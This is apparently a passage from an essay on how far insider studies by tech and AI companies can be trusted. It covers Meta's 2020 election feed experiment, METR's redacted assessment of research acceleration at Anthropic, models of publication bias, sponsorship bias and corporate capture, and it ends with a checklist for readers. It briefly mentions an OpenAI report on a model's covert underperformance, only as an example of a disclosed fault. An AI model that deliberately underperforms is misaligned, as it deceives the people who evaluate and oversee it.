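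The report is mostly about a model's behaviour. OpenAI can publish a fault in a model as a technical discovery, warn other developers and get some credit for honesty. It would find it much harder to publish a study of whether its managers ignored warnings or set launch dates too early, because readers could blame particular people. That autumn, California's attorney general had also subpoenaed the company over cybersecurity incidents and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating its safety practices, so hiding a serious fault would have been riskier than usual. The report is good evidence that OpenAI will disclose problems with its models, but much weaker evidence that its staff could publish research critical of its executives.

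## Outside researchers given inside access at Meta and Anthropic

Two other arrangements lasted longer than the six days that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research in 2026. Meta worked for years with outside academics on a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. In 2026 Anthropic opened internal records to METR for eleven weeks so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Both companies let outsiders see things that normally only employees see, and both gave up some control over what the outsiders published.

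### The rules of Meta's election study

Facebook (now Meta) announced the study in August 2020. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and recruited fifteen other academics. Meta employees co-authored the papers with them, so the papers are insider studies, though the work was done under unusual rules.

The academics took no pay from Meta, which covered the research costs. For each study, the team wrote a pre-registration, a dated plan that sets out the hypotheses and the analysis before anyone has seen the results. Readers can compare the paper with the plan to see whether researchers dropped an unwelcome outcome or switched to a more flattering measure. The academics who led a paper had the final say over its text. Meta could check a manuscript for privacy and legal problems, but had agreed not to block it because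 of its findings.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as an independent observer. He sat in on meetings, interviewed people on both sides and was free to publish his own account.

Under these rules, Meta couldn't have ordered researchers to withdraw a paper, as Google ordered Timnit Gebru to do, and its lawyers couldn't have made them replace "concerns" with "considerations". It would also have been hard for Meta to quietly drop a study once the results looked bad, because the plan for it already existed.

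### Three months without the algorithm

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms make people more politically divided. They recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who agreed to take part. They randomly assigned participants to use either the normal feed or a chronological one, with the newest posts first, from late September to late December 2020. They then compared the two groups' survey answers and activity on the platforms.

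Facebook participants with the normal feed spent 73 percent more time per day on the site than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, so the change cut people's time on Facebook by about a fifth. The chronological feed also showed people more political posts and, on Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts. But Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on people's dislike of the other party, their views on issues or their political knowledge.

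Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those three months. But the experiment changed only the participants' feeds, while their friends kept posting for an audience the algorithm selected. Three months is also a short time to change attitudes people have held for years. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, nonetheless presented the project's first papers as further evidence that the key features of Meta's platforms don't cause harmful polarisation on their own. Meta had given up control over the papers, but it could still describe them to the press however it liked.

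### "Independence by permission"

Wagner (2023) published *Independence by permission* alongside the project's first papers. He judged the research rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but he did not think other companies and universities should copy the project, because the academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. Meta's staff handled the raw data and did much to shape the agenda and pace of the work.

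He also argued that outside researchers "don't know what they don't know" about a company's data and code, and that the company has little incentive to tell them. An academic can ask for a measurement only if she knows that Meta records it. Pre-registration doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

### The feed changed during the experiment

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes, known as "break glass" measures, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes overlapped with the experiment. Using data on links that people viewed on Facebook, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the measures cut the share of misinformation by about a quarter. Participants with the normal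 feed therefore saw less misinformation than they usually would have. Readers of the experiment's results could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

In a rough hypothetical, participants with the cleaned-up feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts and those with the chronological feed saw 169. If the measures had removed a quarter of such posts from the cleaned-up feed, the everyday algorithm would have shown about 133, and the chronological feed would have contained only 27 percent more than that. This probably overstates the correction, because the measures covered only part of the three months and some of them may have affected both feeds. To account for the whole difference, the measures would have had to remove about 41 percent of such posts.

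Guess and colleagues replied that Meta's changes could have affected their results, but that their paper had already warned that a different algorithm might produce different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment, which compared the two feeds people actually had, but a weaker defence of the write-up, because a general warning doesn't tell readers that Meta had deliberately altered one of the feeds. The changes weren't secret, since newspapers had reported some of them in November 2020.

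None of the project's safeguards covered this. Meta could affect the result without touching the paper because it ran the system the academics were measuring. There is no good evidence that it made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious public reason to make them. But such agreements should require the company to log every relevant change to the product and the authors to publish the log.

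### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had roughly two and a half full-time-equivalent staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staffing data, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

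In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the score rose in two periods:

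acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before)

This came to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the company made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

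The inside access clearly helped here. As Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the unreleased models' scores make it harder to believe that Anthropic made one big jump and then carried on at the old pace. Someone who saw only the released models could still argue that.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people now test ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

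In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher may set up an experiment twelve times faster but still wait just as long for the training run to finish. Anthropic's 2025 staff survey relied on estimates like these, and METR could compare them with records of how fast the models were actually improving.

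### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence" METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

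According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. The company's reason is plausible for much of this, since a rival that learned which training methods had produced the largest gains could copy them. The reason is harder to assess for the bottlenecks, which matter a great deal to the public because they affect whether progress will keep speeding up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but readers can't examine the analysis.

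Readers also can't tell whether they would have reached METR's conclusion from the same evidence. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same documents might therefore have settled on 1.5 or 2.5 without making a mistake.

Disclosed redactions are still much better than the silent edits that Google's researchers described in 2020. Readers of METR's assessment know that material is missing, roughly what it concerned and who removed it. If Anthropic had removed it without notice, the benchmark index would have looked like METR's main evidence, and the case would have seemed weaker than METR thought it was.

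### The August risk report

METR had also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa recounts. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 for one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two rather than less than two.

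In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

The public statement literally matched Anthropic's best estimate, because 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's doubt about that estimate. This is a serious omission when the number is so close to a line in the company's safety policy, since an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is weak evidence of being below the line. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the omission well, because admitting that the true figure might exceed two wouldn't help a rival build a better model. Anthropic may have been protecting its reputation, or somebody may have shortened a careful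 passage badly. Readers of the public report had no way to notice the omission.

METR had criticised Anthropic's February report on a related point, saying the company had considered whether AI could fully automate research but had missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before that. METR added that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence to go on.

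### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not dispute METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote on X that many of the conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He also wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

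Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic had already met its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the policy requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

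METR and Anthropic still disagree about the present rate. METR measured against Anthropic's rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and part of that period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which is harder to double. METR's figure of about two could therefore be right even if Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling under its own rule. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the redacted measures.

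On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for METR's full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic "broadly" agreed with METR but could not share such commercially sensitive information. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify, but did not mention the August report.

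Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Rivals would learn nothing from a document that stays with the committee, so to refuse for its stated reason, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak it. Otherwise, it would have to give another reason.

### Who controlled what

| | Meta's election study | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
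| Pay | None for the academics; Meta covered research costs | None; Anthropic supplied free use of its models |
| Questions | Academics and Meta staff chose together | METR chose its methods; Anthropic dropped one planned check |
| Data | Meta's staff handled the raw records | Anthropic held the records and could decline requests |
| Text | Lead academics had the final say | METR wrote it; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
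| Veto | Meta agreed not to block findings | METR describes redaction rights, not a veto |
| Later checks | Approved researchers can use an archive of de-identified data | Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence |

The outside academics at Meta were in a stronger position than METR once they had results, because other researchers can apply to reanalyse their data and nobody can do that with METR's. But METR had no company co-authors, and it studied something more central to the company's business. Meta could tolerate a paper about chronological feeds, whereas Anthropic's research speed affects its competitors and investors and bears on the rules it has set itself.

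Anthropic influenced which questions METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on the subject, so Anthropic didn't suppress a finding. But the figure might have embarrassed a company that often talks about safety, and outsiders now can't find out whether it would have.

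The terms have also varied between METR projects. For a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for the company's launch safety report. For an October review of another part of the August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their own conclusions after its feedback. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would probably not have heard of a review that Anthropic vetoed.

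On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms for six METR employees with access similar to its own staff's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the company cannot veto their reports, but it can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

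Some critics doubt that METR meets this standard. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the assessment team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

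METR criticized the August report, which is good evidence that these ties did not make it a mouthpiece. But Gyges is right about authority. METR could not insist on the computing check or publish the evidence it found most persuasive, and it acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it complained about redactions. Meta's academics had a similar problem, but they had university jobs and other subjects to study. METR exists to evaluate AI developers, so it has more to lose if they stop giving it access.

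## How far company review can distort the published record

METR told readers that Anthropic had removed evidence from its assessment. Most insider studies carry no such notice, so readers have to estimate how much company review has changed the published record.

### A model with 100 studies

Suppose a company's employees finish 100 studies of its products and practices, half of them favourable to the company. The company clears 90 percent of the favourable studies and 30 percent of the others for publication, so 45 favourable and 15 unfavourable papers come out. Even if all 60 papers are accurate, the published record is 75 percent favourable, compared with 50 percent of the completed studies.

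A reader who knew how much more readily the company clears good news could undo the distortion:

odds of a favourable result among finished studies = odds among published studies ÷ clearance ratio

If company review clears 90 percent of favourable studies and 30 percent of unfavourable ones, the clearance ratio is 3. With 45 favourable and 15 unfavourable studies published, the published odds are 3 to 1. Dividing by the clearance ratio gives odds of 1 to 1, so 50 percent of the finished studies were favourable. For the same published record, a ratio of 1.5 would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent favourable, and a ratio of 9 would give 25 percent.

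Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, prove that the distortion depends only on the ratio between the rates at which different kinds of results are published. A company that cleared 9 percent of one kind of result and 3 percent of another would distort the proportions exactly as much as one that cleared 90 and 30 percent, though readers would have far fewer papers.

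They also show how to estimate the ratio from replications, which repeat a published experiment with new participants. If publication didn't depend on results, a strong original followed by a weak repeat would be about as common as the reverse, so any imbalance shows that results affected publication. They estimate that statistically significant results in experimental economics and psychology were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, significant findings of job losses were about 3 times as likely to be published as insignificant findings. These ratios reflect choices by researchers and journals. No comparable estimate exists for an AI company's review, and outsiders would need to repeat many insider studies to make one.

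Antidepressant trials are a real case much like the model, because American drug companies must report all their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) compared the FDA's files on four newer drugs with the journal articles. The FDA had judged 15 of 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative, six were never published, and two were published together in a paper that highlighted a positive result. Readers could therefore find 24 trials, of which 17 (71 percent) looked positive.

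The record was worse for older antidepressants, with only 11 percent of negative trials reported openly. Turner and colleagues think later rules on registering trials probably explain much of the improvement.

The drugs' apparent benefit was less distorted than the count of successes. The newer drugs' standardized effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an overstatement of about a fifth. A selective record can make results look far more unanimous than they were while still showing roughly the right effect size.

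AI companies don't have to give any agency a full list of their studies, so readers can't look up the clearance ratio. The best they can do is try several values and check whether their conclusion holds for each.

### Why bad news needs less of a discount

The same correction makes an unfavourable paper more convincing. Suppose a company keeps studying a product until one study passes review, and each study has an 80 percent chance of being right about whether the product is safe.

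If the product is safe, 100 studies would produce 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable results. At the clearance rates above, the company would clear 72 of the favourable studies and 6 of the unfavourable ones, so 92 percent of the cleared studies would be favourable. If the product is unsafe, 100 studies would produce 20 favourable and 80 unfavourable results. The company would clear 18 of the favourable studies and 24 of the unfavourable ones, so 43 percent of the cleared studies would be favourable.

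Without selective review, a reader who starts out thinking that the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe would be 80 percent sure of either kind of paper's conclusion. With selective review, a favourable paper should make the reader only 68 percent sure that the product is safe (92 / (92 + 43)), because the company may have blocked some bad results first. An unfavourable paper should make the reader 88 percent sure that it is unsafe.

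Edits to the wording push the same way, since company reviewers are more likely to soften a criticism than to sharpen it.

Company review can distort the record only for findings that the company would dislike, which may not include criticism of "practitioners" in general or of a feature it is already dropping. A study that passes review can still be wrong because of chance or a poor method, and an author with a grievance can be as biased as an employer.

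### What the model leaves out

The model starts with finished studies, but a company can also influence which studies its staff begin. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality devices. The employees also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, a clearance ratio could not correct for the effect of their advice.

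AI research shows signs of a similar gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading AI companies and universities. Companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Companies may have been avoiding these problems, but alignment was also becoming more urgent as models improved, and a company may have hired more people who work on it.

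Delay can distort the record even when a company blocks nothing. If staff finish five favourable and five unfavourable studies a month, and the unfavourable ones wait six months, readers will have 60 favourable papers and 30 unfavourable ones after a year. After ten years they will have 600 and 570, but few people will still care about a ten-year-old AI model, so the early imbalance is the one that affects decisions.

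Researchers can also apply different standards to favorable and unfavorable findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta's staff used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, while the 2020 election project corrected strictly for the number of outcomes it tested. In one of the project's experiments, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who stopped using the platform. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 1.5 percent before the correction and 7.6 percent after it, so the team did not count the result as significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the election team, because strict correction is good practice when a study has many outcomes, and the lenient threshold in the well-being study is harder to defend.

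Finally, a company may clear some kinds of unfavourable studies more often than others, which a single ratio doesn't capture. Suppose the 50 unfavourable studies consist of 25 about faulty models and 25 about careless managers, and the company clears 12 of the first group and 3 of the second. The overall record would still be 75 percent favourable, but readers would see four papers about faulty models for every one about careless managers.

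Companies' filings to US investors have a similar imbalance. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 harmful AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to democracy or to the supply of reliable information. These percentages can't be applied to research, because companies are legally required to tell investors about financial risks, not every harm. But companies have the same incentive when they review research, since a technical fault is easier to admit than harm to the public.

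### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on corporate bias comes from medicine. Cochrane's review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
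| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not given |

If half of the other studies favoured the product, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would. Selective publication alone could produce that gap with a clearance ratio of about 1.7, well below the 3 in the model. Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap, since sponsored studies were at least as good on the standard checks and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The figure for agreement between conclusions and results suggests that the numbers in a company's paper may be more reliable than the summary.

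A sponsor can pay for a trial that outsiders run, so sponsored trials with an author from industry are a closer parallel to insider studies than sponsored trials in general. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) reports that the results of industry-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor in 301 of the 329 that had such an author (91.5 percent) and in 63 of the 80 that didn't (78.8 percent). The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with an industry author, about what a clearance ratio of 3 would produce. But companies may put their own staff on the most promising drugs, and most highly cited trials are successes anyway.

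Bias in AI companies' studies probably runs in the same direction as in sponsored drug trials, but its size may differ. An AI company can block its employees' papers outright, which few drug sponsors can do to a university. Unlike a drug trial, an interview study about ethics teams has no clear winner, so bias is more likely to affect its topic and wording.

Direct evidence from AI products is thin and mixed. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled tests of software that looks for broken bones on scans. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in four industry-funded studies and 89 percent in 11 other studies. But it correctly cleared only 86 percent of patients without fractures in the funded studies, compared with 90 percent in the others. The margins of error overlap, so these differences could be due to chance. Or the funded studies may have used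 software set to flag more scans, which catches more fractures but also raises more false alarms.

Research on social media is a closer comparison because it involves some of the same companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 articles in leading journals. They found that 49 percent had an author who had recently worked for, been funded by or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20 percent of the articles revealed any such tie. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one.

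The definition of a tie is broad, since writing one paper with a Google employee counts, and the researchers didn't test whether tied authors reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. They did find that ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation and rare in work on how the platforms themselves behave. Companies may have steered authors towards studying users, or chosen to support people who already did.

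Disclosure is a smaller problem for insider studies, which print the employer's name under the title. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) report that 27.65 percent of language-processing papers from 2000 to 2024 had an author from industry, and that the share was over a third in 2024. They propose that the field's main conferences require a statement of conflicts of interest, as journals do. That would help disclose the ties of consultants and grant holders, but readers of an insider study already know about the job and still need to know what the employer did to the paper.

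### The corporate capture argument

Some critics think correcting individual papers doesn't address the main problem, which is that corporate money shapes the whole field. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021), Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation argues that recent advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control. Academics who need these resources depend on the companies, which can therefore influence what anyone learns about AI. She compares this to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War, when dissenters were punished.

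*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies set up a research council that boasted of nearly 2,600 papers by independent scientists. Much of that research was sound but dealt with other subjects, because the people who controlled the funding, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking.

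"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 had received money directly from large technology companies. Counting earlier jobs and graduate school funding, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie. The funding of another 16 professors couldn't be traced, and a graduate fellowship from ten years ago is weak evidence of bias. The paper argues that the companies' money influences academics, but doesn't claim that the companies intend it to.

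A company can distort the published record without changing any researcher's mind. If it funds only researchers who already think that users cause most of the trouble on social media, those researchers will publish more, get better jobs and train more students. Company-backed work also gets more attention. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that 12 percent of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2 percent of papers that acknowledged no funding. Some of that gap is surely because companies can afford bigger experiments.

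Even the critics largely accept that without insiders there would be little evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) reject an "absolute firewall" between industry and universities for the same reason. Only Twitter could have run its experiment on political posts, and a boycott of company research would have left the public knowing less about Twitter.

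The reply is a good reason to read insider studies, but it doesn't answer the complaint that companies decide which questions get studied. The capture argument is right about that, but it doesn't much help a reader judge a particular paper, since nearly everyone in the field has some tie to industry.

The critics' remedies would help with both problems. Abdalla and Abdalla want laws that force companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) want journals to require independent ethics approval for company research on people, and perhaps registration of each study. Registration would show how much of this research goes unpublished. If outsiders also had the results of the unpublished studies, they could calculate the clearance ratio instead of guessing it.

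### Judging an insider study

Until then, a reader can work through seven checks:

1. Find out who employed the authors during the work, and which answer that employer would have liked.
2. Look for a statement about company review. If there isn't one, assume that the company read the paper first.
3. Find out who could block the paper or demand changes. Outside co-authors help most when they can publish without the company's permission.
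4. Check how the researchers found their participants, and whether the employer could learn who said what.
5. See whether the results are about a named company. If they aren't, don't use them to praise or blame one.
6. Look for findings that the employer would rather not print, and give them extra weight. Read the numbers before the summary.
7. Look for someone outside the company who has repeated the work or examined the evidence.

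The calculation is also worth repeating with clearance ratios of 1.5 and 3 for a group of favourable papers from one company. Nobody can run these checks on unpublished papers, such as those Google DeepMind reportedly held back. The answers for the main published cases follow.

| Study | Authors' employers | Review and veto | People or data | Tied to a named firm? | Unfavourable content | Outside check |
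|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duran and colleagues, interviews on RAI | Microsoft, one university | Not stated | Anonymous volunteers | No | Yes, about unnamed leaders | Similar complaints in other studies |
| Madaio and colleagues (2024), interviews on RAI training | Mostly Google | Not stated | Anonymous, partly the authors' contacts | No | Yes, about the profession | Similar complaints in other studies |
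| Raji and colleagues, audit method | Google, Partnership on AI | Google could refuse papers | Invented clients | No | No real results | No trial reported |
| Yee and colleagues, image cropping | Twitter | Not stated | Celebrity photographs | Yes | Yes | Public code |
| Huszár and colleagues, political posts | Twitter staff | Not stated | Random groups of users | Yes | Yes | Calculations only |
| Bender and colleagues, language models | Google, University of Washington | Google ordered withdrawal | Published research | Partly | Yes | Conference reviewers |
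| Anthropic's staff survey | Anthropic | Not stated | Named staff, many self-selected | Yes | Some, mostly in quotations | None of the productivity figures |
| Richmond, jobs and AI | OpenAI | Not stated | Job data, sorted partly by GPT-5.4 | No, about occupations | Some | Partial, from payroll research |
| OpenAI's report on covert underperformance | OpenAI | OpenAI published it itself | Its own model | Yes | Yes, about the model | None known |
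| Guess and colleagues, election feeds | Universities, Meta | Academics had the final say | Consenting users, assigned at random | Yes | Some | Observer, data archive |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR | Anthropic could redact | Company records and interviews | Yes | Some | None of the redacted evidence |
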